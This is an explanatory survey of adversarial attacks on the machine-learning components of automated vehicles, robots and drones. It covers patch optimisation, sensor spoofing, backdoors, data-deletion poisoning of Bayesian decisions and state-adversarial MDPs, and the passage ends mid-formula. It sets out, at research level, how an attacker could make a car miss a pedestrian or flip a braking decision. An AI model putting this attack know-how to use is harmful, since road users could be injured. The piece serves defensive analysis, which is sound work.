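# Adversarial Attacks on the Machine-Learning Components Behind Decisions in Robots, Automated Vehicles and Drones

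## How an autonomous system chooses an action, and where an attacker can interfere

The software in robots, automated vehicles and drones uses readings from cameras and other sensors to estimate what is around the machine, then picks a suitable movement. Much of this work is now done by machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from training data instead of following hand-written rules. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the models' inputs or training data to make the machine move wrongly. An attacker may be able to do this without breaking into the vehicle's computer, for example by placing a printed pattern beside the road or aiming a laser at a sensor.

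The field grew out of research on spam filters and image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early attacks of this type to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute them against neural networks. Research on driving began in 2017, according to *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of AI components in automated driving. The earliest of those papers argued that such attacks on a car's object detector were not a concern. Later researchers disagreed, and they still dispute how often a fooled model makes a car misbehave.

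### From the sensors to the brakes

When a car approaches a pedestrian crossing as someone steps off the kerb, its cameras record the colours and markings of the scene. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures the shape and distance of surfaces, while radar measures speed and works better in rain and fog. A detector marks one region of this data as a pedestrian and draws a box around it. Meanwhile, a localisation module works out where the car is on its map.

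The tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object with a position and a speed, and it can keep tracking the pedestrian through a frame or two in which the detector misses them. A prediction module then estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. The planner compares possible manoeuvres, such as braking or carrying on, and outputs a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Finally, a controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

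Detection almost always uses a learned model, and prediction often does too. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists recurrent and graph neural networks among the common choices for prediction. The other stages may be learned or conventionally engineered. In the representative system that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) assembled for *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, everything after the detector was conventional engineering. The tracker used a Kalman filter, a standard formula for updating a position estimate from noisy measurements. The planner came from Apollo, Baidu's driving software. A PID controller set the speed using the gap between desired and actual speed, the accumulated past gap and the gap's rate of change.

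Learned models are increasingly used in the later stages of this chain. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) describes neural networks that supplement or replace PID controllers, and planners that contain vision-language models. A PID controller doesn't take images as input, so a pattern on a wall can't affect it directly, but it will execute a bad trajectory. Warehouse robots and drones use much the same chain with different sensors and motors.

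### The choice in formulas

Decision-theoretic control means choosing actions by weighing the probability of each outcome against its cost or benefit. The basic quantity is the expected utility of an action $a$:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} P(s)\,U(s,a)$$

Here $s$ ranges over the possible situations (someone is crossing, nobody is crossing), $P(s)$ is the estimated probability of each, and $U(s,a)$ scores the result of taking action $a$ in it. The system takes the action with the highest total. Failing to brake for a pedestrian may kill them, while braking unnecessarily wastes a little time, so even a modest probability of a pedestrian gives braking the higher total. An attacker who lowers that probability enough reverses the choice without changing the scores or the rule.

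Driving is a long series of such choices, each of which affects the next. A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes the series with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and a transition function:

$$T(s,a,s')=P(s_{t+1}=s' \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

The current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. The rewards encode what the designer wants. For a car nearing a partly hidden crossing, *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) sets rewards of +100 for completing the path, −50 for failing to yield and −5 for exceeding 6 metres per second while no crossing pedestrian is visible. If an attacker hides the pedestrian, the −50 penalty has almost no effect on the calculation.

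A policy is the rule that maps what the system observes or believes to the action it takes. In an MDP, where the state is visible, it has the form $a=\pi(s)$. Its value function gives the total reward that the system can expect from a state onward if it keeps to the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,\pi(s_t)) \,\middle|\, s_0=s\right]$$

$R$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

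A real car never sees the whole state. A parked van may block the view of the kerb, and no camera records a pedestrian's intentions. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, therefore adds a set of possible observations $z$ and a model of how likely each one is, as Bouton and colleagues (2017), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, set out for urban driving:

$$O(s,a,z)=P(z \mid s,a)$$

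In place of a known state the system keeps a belief state $b$, a probability for every state that might be the true one. After each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')=\eta\,O(s',a,z)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

The factor $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy now takes the belief as its input, $a=\pi(b)$. For example, *PORCA* (2018), a planner for driving among many pedestrians, uses one algorithm to draw the path and a POMDP to set the speed along it. A POMDP policy can also choose actions that gather information. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, describes such a policy for a car that is uncertain whether a pedestrian means to cross. The policy gathers information about this when it is worth having.

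An attacker can interfere with this calculation by falsifying the observation $z$. The update still runs correctly but yields a wrong belief, and the policy returns an action that would be sensible if that belief were true. A state-adversarial MDP models an adversary who alters what the system observes at every step. An attack during training instead corrupts the system's estimates of $T$, $O$ or $R$, or the policy itself.

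Many working systems never compute a full belief state. Instead, their planner scores candidate trajectories with a cost function, or a trained network has learned the trade-offs from examples. This matters for security because a planner that receives "no pedestrian" as a fact, with no measure of uncertainty, may keep the car at speed when that uncertainty might otherwise have slowed it.

### Three designs

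The chain from detector to controller described above is a modular pipeline. Engineers can inspect what passes between its stages and write safety rules into it. Shen and colleagues found in 2022 that the driving industry overwhelmingly preferred this design for those reasons. Its weakness, as *AD²* (2026) notes, is that errors pass from one stage to the next and the stages are not trained together for the final task. An attacker can target one model, usually the detector, but the attack succeeds only if the error survives the later stages.

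An end-to-end policy replaces most or all of the chain with a single network that maps sensor data to steering and speed. Developers train it by having it imitate human drivers, or by trial and error with rewards. An attacker can target the steering or braking output directly, with no separate planner to get past. Many such systems keep some conventional parts. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined driving programs from a public competition and found that many output waypoints, positions for the car to pass through, which a PID controller turns into commands. Two of the programs also have a satellite-positioning rule. If the waypoints point too far from the next target on the route, the program discards them and steers towards the target.

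The newest design also uses language. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produces a sequence of actions; *ReasonBreak* (2026) cites examples in both robot manipulation and driving. In related systems, a vision-language model writes a plan, which a conventional controller carries out. In both cases, an attacker can now change the machine's movement through words as well as images. According to *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), an altered image can distort the model's reading of the scene and, through that, the action.

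Commercial systems increasingly mix these designs. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the robotaxi company's hybrid design. A fast module fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a vision-language model interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder uses both to predict other road users' behavior and generate trajectories. A separate layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The chipmaker NVIDIA has presented a comparable arrangement for its Alpamayo driving models, in which a classical system and a reasoning model each propose a trajectory and an arbitration layer picks one,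 according to Nikkei Business's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry summit.

A checking layer makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on the source of the layer's scene estimate. If the layer uses the same estimate that the attacker has corrupted, it will accept a trajectory that runs through an undetected pedestrian.

### Types of attack

An evasion attack alters the inputs of a model already in use. The altered input is an adversarial example, and in its basic form the attacker finds it by solving an optimisation problem:

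$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=y^{*}$$

The attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that makes the model $f$ output a chosen wrong answer $y^{*}$. The size of the change might be measured by the largest alteration to any single pixel. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer is enough. An attacker who can read the model's internals computes how each pixel influences the output and adjusts the pixels accordingly, often so slightly that a person sees no difference.

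Nobody standing on a pavement can edit every pixel of a passing car's camera image. An adversarial patch, a printed or projected pattern confined to one area of the scene, gets round this. It can be as gaudy as the attacker likes, but it has to work from many distances and angles. Wong and colleagues therefore optimise the patch $p$ over a whole set $X$ of images recorded along the approach. In simplified form:

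$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{x\in X} A\big(M(x+p)\big)+\lambda\,C(p)$$

$M$ is the driving model and $x+p$ is an image with the patch drawn in at the right size and angle. The penalty $C$, with weight $\lambda$, discourages colours that a printer cannot reproduce, among other things. The score $A$ falls as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. If the model outputs a braking command between 0 and 1, an attacker who wants to stop the car sets $A$ to one minus that command. To steer the car out of its lane, the attacker uses a different $A$ in the same procedure.

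Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor a false physical signal. Shen and colleagues list laser pulses that add points to a lidar scan, fake satellite signals that shift a car's estimated position, and sound waves that disturb the motion sensor in a camera's stabiliser. Spoofing can mislead hand-written software as easily as a neural network, because the measurement is false.

A poisoning attack corrupts the data or rewards from which a model learns. One form plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger later sets off. The model performs normally in every test that lacks the trigger, which makes the flaw hard to find. In one attack that Shen and colleagues list, the trigger for an end-to-end driving model appears on a roadside billboard. NIST points out that a backdoor attacker has to both tamper with training and later present the trigger to the finished model.

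Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model's internals. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and either sends the model many inputs and watches the outputs, or builds an adversarial example against a substitute model and hopes it also works on the real one. Gray-box attacks use partial knowledge. NIST defends assuming white-box access as a test against the worst case, even though a stranger at the roadside may seem unlikely to have it, and some driving models are open for anyone to download. Two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed assumed white-box access.

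### What the attacker wants

At the crossing, five aims are worth separating.

| Aim | False estimate or output | Possible wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | The detector misses the pedestrian | The car does not brake |
| Invent an object | Spoofed lidar points register as a person | The car brakes hard on an empty road |
| Displace an object | The pedestrian appears two metres further away | The car brakes too late |
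| Stop the machine | A false obstacle persists, or the braking output stays high | The car blocks the road |
| Steer it to a chosen goal | The planned path bends, or the estimated position drifts | The car leaves its lane |

The same aims apply to other machines. False satellite positions might lead a drone to land where the attacker chooses, and a robot arm might reach for the wrong object. One persistent error can keep a car stopped, but directing it to a particular place is harder because it takes a series of errors that remain consistent with one another as the view changes. Attacks can also do harm without causing a collision, and Shen and colleagues count broken traffic rules and stranded vehicles among the goals of published attacks.

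### Fooling the model and fooling the machine

An attack succeeds at the component level when the attacked model gives the wrong output, and at the system level when the whole machine does the wrong thing, such as running a stop sign. Suppose a patch makes the detector miss the pedestrian in six frames out of ten. The attack works well by the measure most common in computer vision, but the tracker may keep tracking the pedestrian through the missed frames and the car may stop as usual. An error at 80 metres may also be harmless if the detector recovers at 50. Conversely, a small shift in the trajectory can be dangerous when somebody is standing close to it.

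Shen and colleagues describe two gaps that an attack has to cross. First, a change in the physical world must produce the intended change in the model's input, despite the effects of distance, lighting and the camera lens. Second, the model's error must change how the vehicle drives. Wang and colleagues argue that a test of this second step has to include the rest of the software, the physics of the vehicle (its braking distance, where the camera sits) and a defined scenario with a speed, a road layout and a criterion for failure. The test also has to run in a closed loop, so that each action changes the next observation. For example, a car that slows a little gives its detector more frames in which to find a pedestrian.

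Tests of the whole system were long uncommon. Only about a quarter of the work that Shen and colleagues surveyed in 2022 included one in any form. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues filtered 9,748 search results by venue and relevance and built their taxonomy of system-level attacks on 21 papers.

The evidence therefore comes in several kinds, each with different limits. A mathematical proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, but a particular car may not meet them. Laboratory experiments on small simulated tasks can repeat an attack thousands of times and isolate its cause, but they often let the attacker alter inputs in ways that no one could manage on a street. Driving simulators can run the full software in a closed loop and crash the car without physical damage or injury. Their results depend on how accurately they render a patch or a laser pulse, and on whether the other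 traffic reacts. Waymo warns that in a plain replay of recorded data, the surrounding cars do not react to the tested car.

Physical trials use real lenses and weather, but Wong and colleagues object that many involve a single custom-built vehicle on a single course, so other researchers can neither reproduce the results nor generalise from them. Tests on commercial products examine the machines people use, but the tester usually sees only the outward behaviour and has to guess which component failed, and a software update can make the finding obsolete. Incident records show what has happened outside research, but a lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none occurred, because an investigator who finds a car stopped for no visible reason may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary fault. Trials of defences cover only the attacks the testers tried, and NIST describes a history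 of researchers testing defences against weak attackers and stronger attackers later breaking them.

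## Theory: how a false input changes a single decision

An expected-utility rule uses a continuous quantity, such as the estimated probability that a pedestrian is present, to choose one of a few actions. Two actions have equal expected utility at some value of that probability, and the choice between them changes only when the estimate crosses this boundary. An attacker therefore needs only enough error to push the estimate across it. Even a larger error has no effect on the action if the estimate stays on the same side.

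### A car at a crossing

Suppose that braking costs 1 unit in lost time and discomfort and always prevents a collision, while hitting a pedestrian costs 1,000. If $p$ is the estimated probability that someone is crossing, then

$$EU(\text{brake})=-1,\qquad EU(\text{continue})=-1000\,p$$

The car brakes when $1000p$ exceeds 1, so the boundary lies at $p=0.001$.

Suppose also that one crossing in a hundred has a pedestrian on it, which gives a prior probability of 0.01. The detector reports 99% of the pedestrians who are there, and it wrongly reports one at 1% of empty crossings. When it reports a pedestrian, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5 and the car brakes. When it reports nothing, the probability is

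$$\frac{0.01\times 0.01}{0.01\times 0.01+0.99\times 0.99}\approx 0.0001$$

and the car continues. An attacker who makes the detector miss a real pedestrian produces this second result. The miss puts the estimate at about a tenth of the boundary value, which is further than the attack needs. With a detector that outputs a graded score, an attack might cut the probability from 0.5 to 0.002 and the car would still brake. Cutting it to 0.0009 would keep the car moving.

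A designer might respond by raising the penalty assigned to a collision. At 10,000, the boundary falls to 0.0001, just below the probability of 0.000102 that remains after a report of nothing. The car would then brake at every crossing, whether or not anyone had attacked it.

The designer could instead include the attacker in the probabilities. Suppose the software allows a 10% chance that someone is present who can hide any pedestrian. The detector then misses a pedestrian with probability $0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.01=0.109$, and after a report of nothing the probability of a pedestrian is

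$$\frac{0.01\times 0.109}{0.01\times 0.109+0.99\times 0.99}\approx 0.0011$$

This is just above the boundary, so the car brakes for the hidden pedestrian. But the detector also reports no pedestrian at 99% of empty crossings, so the car brakes at those too. At the other 1%, it brakes because of a false detection. The car now brakes whatever the detector reports, so the detector no longer affects the decision.

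This result is less severe if the car can also slow down. Suppose slowing has a cost of 0.2 and cuts the expected cost of meeting a pedestrian from 1,000 to 300. Slowing is then the best choice for any probability between about 0.0003 and 0.0027, including the 0.0011 above, so the car would slow at empty crossings rather than stop. The decision now has two boundaries instead of one, and crossing either has a smaller effect.

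The same costs make it easy to stop a car that ought to keep going. On a stretch of road where pedestrians are rare, with a prior of 0.0001, one false detection gives

$$\frac{0.0001\times 0.99}{0.0001\times 0.99+0.9999\times 0.01}\approx 0.0098$$

The car is right to brake even though the probability that the road is empty is above 99%, because hitting a person is far worse than braking unnecessarily. Allowing for an attacker is more dangerous here than in the first case. If the software assumes a 10% chance that someone is faking pedestrians on an empty road, a detection raises the probability of a pedestrian only to 0.0009, and the car drives on even when the detector has found a real person.

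### Why more frames may not help

A camera supplies many frames a second, so later frames can correct a mistake made in one if the errors are independent. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians at random in each frame has a one-in-a-million chance of missing the same pedestrian in three consecutive frames. But a printed patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, because the patch is still there. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that learning systems rely on the assumption of independent data from one unchanging distribution, and that an adversary who adapts to the system breaks this assumption.

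The table continues the first example, with a prior of 0.01. The middle column treats every frame as independent evidence. The right-hand column assumes a 10% chance that an attacker is hiding the pedestrian in every frame.

| Consecutive frames with no detection | Probability of a pedestrian, frames independent | Probability of a pedestrian, persistent attack possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00111 |
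| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.00103 |
| 3 | 0.00000001 | 0.00104 |
| 10 | about $10^{-22}$ | 0.00112 |

If the software treats frames as independent, ten empty frames bring its estimated probability of a clear road close to 1. If a persistent attack is possible, the later frames add almost no information, because a hidden pedestrian and an empty road produce the same sequence. The probability that a pedestrian is present stays close to the prior multiplied by the chance of an attack, here $0.01\times 0.1=0.001$. It rises slightly by the tenth frame because an empty road should have produced an occasional false detection by then. Glare or a dirty lens can also cause repeated errors, so the independence assumption is doubtful even without an attacker. With an attacker, the assumption leads the software to assign the highest probability to a clear road when the attack is working well. An attacker who varies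 the false input over time poses a further problem, which depends on how each action changes the next observation.

### Where a false input enters a driving-mode manager

A car can use expected utility for decisions other than braking. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) applies it to who should be driving. Its mode manager is for cars that drive themselves only under certain conditions and may ask the driver to take over. The manager chooses among three modes: autonomous, manual, and emergency, in which the car stops as quickly as it safely can.

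The manager uses the sensor data collected so far, $D$, to make three forecasts for the next few seconds, for example ten intervals of half a second. The first is the probability that the car's operating conditions, such as weather, road type and speed, will soon fall outside the range its designers allowed for. The second covers the objects and people around the car. The third covers the driver, whose attention the car has to infer from signs such as blinking and head position.

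Each mode $m$ then gets an expected utility:

$$EU(m)=\iint U(m,\tau,Y,H,g)\;p(Y,H\mid D)\;dY\,dH$$

Here $\tau$ is the planned trajectory, $Y$ the future surroundings, $H$ the driver's future state and $g$ the latest operating conditions. The utility $U$ can include safety, comfort, travel time and fuel.

In autonomous mode, the manager first compares the forecast probability of leaving the permitted conditions with a critical threshold. Below the threshold, the car stays in autonomous mode. Above it, the manager compares the expected utilities of manual and autonomous driving. If manual driving has the higher value, the car asks the driver to take over. If autonomous driving does, the car goes into emergency mode, because the autonomous system is the better driver but is about to leave the conditions it can handle. The manager issues an ordinary warning when the probability exceeds a lower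 threshold, and it also issues a warning when it observes something that its forecast had rated very improbable.

Ríos Insua and colleagues do not model an attacker, and in their simulation the car perceives objects "without confusion", but their equations show how a false input would affect a decision. All three forecasts depend on $D$, so a false reading affects the threshold check, the utility comparison and the warnings. An attacker who hides a hazard can keep the first probability below its threshold, so that the manager never compares the modes. An attacker who invents a hazard can push the probability above the threshold and cause a handover or an emergency stop, either of which may suit the attacker. A pedestrian who appears unexpectedly may trigger the warning about improbable observations, but a hidden pedestrian on a road forecast to be empty will not.

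False readings can also have a lasting effect, because the simulated car learns how often hazards occur. The simulated road is straight and divided into cells, each of which is clear or contains a rock or a puddle. The car starts with a count of one for every possible transition, such as clear to puddle, and adds one each time it observes that transition. After ten clear-to-clear transitions, and with no rock in view, it estimates a 1 in 12 chance of a puddle two cells ahead if the next cell is clear. Three false puddles, each reported straight after a clear cell, would raise this estimate to 4 in 15, or about 0.27, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.25. The car would then raise the alarm on a clear road with no further interference, until enough true observations had lowered the estimate again.

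A false input can also change the decision through the estimate of the driver's state. The simulation uses three possible blink readings, and the highest is seven times as likely from a distracted driver as from an attentive one. If the odds are even beforehand, that reading puts the probability of distraction at 0.875. At this level the car can still hand over control, but it sounds a warning. Replacing the highest reading with the lowest would reduce the probability to 0.125, and the car would hand over control to a distracted driver without a warning.

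Ríos Insua and colleagues simulated 1,000 trips of 1,000 cells each, and every crash occurred in manual mode with a distracted driver, which is why handovers matter. Crashes and skids fell substantially when they changed the thresholds so that the car spent less time in manual mode. They attribute the crashes to human error, but the set-up favours the machine. The car always sees a rock three cells ahead, travels at most three cells per time step and reacts at once, so in autonomous mode it can always stop in time. An attacker who could hide the rock would remove that guarantee.

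### Corrupting the data behind a decision

So far the false input has mostly arrived while the car is driving. Ríos Insua and Naveiro (2023), in *Matemáticas y vehículos autónomos*, consider this more likely than an attack on the training data. They expect training data to be trustworthy because the manufacturer controls the car's design, but data the car collects on the road may be attacked. The two kinds of data can overlap, as with the puddle counts, because a car that keeps learning trains on the data it collects while driving.

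An attacker might have to change very little to alter a decision, as an invented example shows. A bend hides a crossing from a car's sensors, so the car uses records of earlier passes to estimate $\theta$, the chance of meeting a pedestrian there. Its prior is equivalent to one pedestrian in 1,000 passes, and the records contain two in another 1,000. The estimate is $3/2000=0.0015$, above the braking boundary of 0.001, so the car brakes. If someone deletes the two records with pedestrians, the estimate falls to $1/1998$, or about 0.0005, and the car drives on. Deleting only 0.2% of the records changes the decision because rare events provide most of the evidence about danger.

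Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, give a general method for finding such deletions. The setting is a decision-maker who has data $X$ and a statistical model with unknown parameters $\theta$. Bayes' rule gives a posterior, a probability distribution over the values that $\theta$ might have. The Bayes action is the one with the highest expected utility under that posterior:

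$$d^{*}=\arg\max_{d}\;E_{\theta\mid X}\left[U(\theta,d)\right]$$

The data affect the choice only through these averages. Averages of this kind, taken over the posterior, are posterior moments. An attacker who wants a particular action $d_A$ can therefore ignore the rest of the posterior and look only at the gap between each rival action $d_k$ and the target:

$$g_k(\theta)=U(\theta,d_k)-U(\theta,d_A)$$

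The target is the unique best action exactly when every $g_k$ has a negative average. At the hidden crossing, with "continue" as the target and "brake" as the only rival, the gap is $1000\theta-1$. The attacker therefore only has to get the average of $\theta$ below 0.001, regardless of the rest of the distribution.

To describe the attack, Naveiro and colleagues give each observation $X_i$ a weight $w_i$. A weight of 0 deletes the observation, 1 leaves it alone, and 2 or more adds copies. The result is a weighted posterior:

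$$\pi_w(\theta\mid X)=\frac{1}{Z(w)}\;\pi(\theta)\,\exp\left(\sum_i w_i\log \pi(X_i\mid\theta)\right)$$

The prior is $\pi(\theta)$, the likelihood $\pi(X_i\mid\theta)$ measures how well a parameter value explains observation $i$, and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A budget limits the total number of deletions and extra copies because the attacker has limited resources and wants to avoid detection.

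The attacker next needs to know which observations matter most. For any function $h$ of the parameters, the answer is a covariance:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}E_{\pi_w}[h(\theta)]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}\big(h(\theta),\,\log\pi(X_i\mid\theta)\big)$$

Giving an observation more weight shifts the posterior towards the parameter values that explain it better than average. If $h$ tends to be high at those values, the covariance is positive and the average of $h$ rises. Deleting the observation has the opposite effect. At the hidden crossing, high values of $\theta$ best explain a record of a pedestrian, so the record's covariance with the gap is positive and the attacker deletes it first.

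The search repeats this calculation, each time drawing new samples from the current posterior, estimating the covariances, and shifting the weights in the direction that moves the gaps towards a chosen negative value. The weights can be fractional during the search, and a last step rounds them to whole numbers. The repetition matters because each observation's influence changes as the posterior moves. In a simulated regression with 200 data points, a faster method that ranked the observations only once stopped making progress because its ranking was out of date.

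The decision experiment used a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes across 85 Minnesota counties. A regulator must decide whether to order radon removal in a new home in Lake County. Removal costs 2,000, and on the full data the expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so the regulator orders it. The attacker, perhaps a developer, can only delete survey records from other counties. Deleting seven records, 0.76% of the data, lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. That is 24 below the cost of removal, although the search had aimed for 50 below as a safety margin.

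Homes in other counties could affect the prediction for Lake County because the model pools data across counties, on the assumption that they resemble one another to some degree. Pooling improves the estimates where data are sparse, but it also lets a deletion in one county shift the prediction in another. Likewise, if a model of pedestrian behaviour pooled data from many crossings, deleting data from one crossing could shift the predictions for another.

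Seven deletions were enough to change the decision for Lake County, which Naveiro and colleagues chose because that decision was close. The expected health cost exceeded the cost of removal by only about 9%. A county with a larger gap would presumably need more deletions. The search does not guarantee the smallest possible attack, so fewer than seven might be enough for Lake County.

Their other experiments changed estimates that were not used to make a decision. In a survey of 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse, frequent flooding was associated with higher zinc levels, with an estimated effect of 0.42 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 samples reduced the estimate to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30, so the link was no longer clear. An attacker can also change the uncertainty while leaving the estimate mostly unchanged. In the simulated regression,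 100 deletions and copies raised the variance of one coefficient from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28, while its mean stayed within about 0.15 of the original value. Naveiro and colleagues describe this budget, half the size of the data set, as deliberately large. A planner that slows down when uncertainty is high could be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the data, the prior, the likelihood and, when targeting a decision, the decision-maker's utility function. None of the experiments involves a vehicle, a robot or a drone. The method needs fresh samples from the posterior at every step, which takes a lot of computation for large models, and many driving networks have no posterior to sample from. The experiments show that a Bayesian decision can depend on very few observations, and the covariance formula explains why. It remains unknown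 how many deletions would flip a decision in a real driving system. A designer could use the same search to find out, since Naveiro and colleagues note that it also works as a check on how fragile a decision is.

Their treatment of continuous actions qualifies the idea of a boundary. A car chooses a speed or a braking force from a range, so even a small error can shift the best choice a little. To induce a target speed, the attacker has to make the expected utility peak there, which means that its slope at that speed must be zero. If the utility curve has a single, sharply curved peak, an attack that gets the slope at the target speed close to zero moves the car close to that speed. A partly successful attack can therefore still affect the car's speed, whereas it may not change a choice between two actions.

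### What to assume about the attacker

The 10% chance of an attack in the braking example was an arbitrary figure, and the result depended on it. Researchers disagree about how a defender should handle this uncertainty. The dominant approach treats the attacker as a player in a game. In the simplest version the defender chooses a defence $d$, the attacker sees it and replies with the attack $a$ that serves the attacker best, and the defender plans for that reply:

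$$a^{*}(d)=\arg\max_{a}EU_A(d,a),\qquad d_{\text{game}}=\arg\max_{d}EU_D\big(d,a^{*}(d)\big)$$

The subscripts $A$ and $D$ mark the attacker's and defender's expected utilities. This order of play corresponds to a white-box attack. A black-box attack corresponds to a game in which neither side sees the other's choice before moving.

The defender has to know the attacker's utilities and probabilities to calculate $a^{*}(d)$. This relies on what game theorists call common knowledge, where each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that the other knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* argues that the assumption is unrealistic in security, where opponents try to conceal this information. Rios Insua and colleagues add that a solution based on a single estimate of the attacker's preferences can be unstable if the estimate is slightly wrong.

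Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, puts a probability on each thing the attacker might do and averages over them:

$$d_{\text{ARA}}=\arg\max_{d}\int EU_D(d,a)\,p_D(a\mid d)\,da$$

The term $p_D(a\mid d)$ is the defender's own probability that the attacker will choose $a$ after seeing $d$. The defender can estimate it by simulation, repeatedly drawing a plausible set of aims and beliefs for the attacker and working out the best attack for someone who holds them. The probability of an attack is the share of runs in which it is best. To classify a suspicious input, the defender likewise considers every original that an attacker could have turned into that input, and weights each by the probability that the attacker would have done so. The 10% term in the braking example is a very simple version of this calculation.

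At the crossing, a game model and adversarial risk analysis can lead to different decisions. Suppose one car brakes only when it detects a pedestrian, while another brakes at every crossing, for a loss of 1 each time. If $q$ is the chance that an attacker hides any pedestrian who is there, the first car's expected loss per crossing is about $0.12+9.9q$. In a game model where the attacker is certainly present and wants a collision, $q$ is 1. The first car's expected loss is then about 10, so the defender chooses to brake at every crossing. Under adversarial risk analysis, the defender makes the same choice only if $q$ is above roughly 9%. At 5%, the first car's expected loss is about 0.6, so braking only on detection is the better choice.

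Game theory can address the charge that it assumes too much by using games of incomplete information. In these games each player has a private type, which could include an attacker who is absent or harmless, and the players hold probabilities over one another's types. Rios Insua and colleagues reply that these models still require both sides to share the same prior over types, and to know that they share it. Both approaches can therefore include uncertainty about the attacker, but they differ over whether the attacker has to agree with the defender's probabilities.

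Dropping that requirement means the defender has to state probabilities about an opponent who may never have attacked before. When neither side sees the other's move, the defender must also model what the attacker expects the defender to do, and then what the attacker thinks the defender expects. Rios Insua and colleagues end this regress at the level where the defender has no more information, and use an uninformative distribution there. The simulations can also take a lot of computing. In small trials on spam filters, the approach preserved accuracy under attack better than an undefended filter did. But a wrong probability can still lead to a harmful decision. At the crossing, whether the car brakes for a hidden pedestrian depends on whether the probability is set at 5% or 10%. A worst-case model doesn't need this probability, but it makes the car stop at every empty crossing.

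*Adversarial Machine Learning* argues that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge, except perhaps insiders. The 2026 poisoning paper assumes such knowledge as a benchmark, so its results are of little use for estimating the probability of an attack, which adversarial risk analysis needs.

Ríos Insua and Naveiro describe an application to driving, in which the other party is self-interested but not hostile. An automated car is deciding whether to change lanes, and a human driver in the next lane will react to its choice. How much the driver values safety over speed is uncertain, so the car samples many possible preferences and computes the driver's best reaction for each. If the car changes lanes, the driver slows down in 86% of the simulations and changes lanes in 14%. If the car stays in its lane, the driver always speeds up. The car then picks the action with the highest expected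 utility given those reactions. It usually changes lanes on a dry road and stays in its lane on a wet one.

These figures come from a stylised model in which 16% of the simulated encounters ended in a major accident even on the dry road. The calculation would be the same if the other driver were an attacker, but the inputs would be harder to find because designers have very few real attackers to learn from, whereas they can observe how ordinary drivers react to a lane change on any motorway.

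## Theory: attacks on a sequence of decisions

An attacker who can falsify a car's observations throughout its approach to a crossing can plan ahead, for example by causing an error that is harmless at first but leaves the car in a worse position later.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) added such an attacker to the Markov decision process (MDP). In their state-adversarial MDP, the attacker changes the observation but not the world. When the true state is $s$, the system observes a false state $\hat s$ and chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid\hat s)$. The next state depends on $a$ and the true state $s$. For example, if a car's positioning system reports a location two metres too far to the left, the car plans a route from that location but drives it from its true one, and may hit a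 wall.

The set $B(s)$ contains the false states the attacker may substitute for $s$, such as all positions within the sensor's normal error. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker's choice depends only on the current state and follows the same rule throughout. In a POMDP, the probability of each observation is fixed in advance, whereas here the attacker picks the observation that is worst for the policy in use.

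### The best attack on a fixed policy

Once a manufacturer has released its software, the policy is fixed and the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. The states are the same as before, the attacker's possible actions are the false states in $B(s)$, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the system's. Showing the system $\hat s$ leads to the next state $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,T(s,a,s')$. Standard methods for solving MDPs can therefore find the best attack. The value that it leaves to the system satisfies

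$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\right]$$

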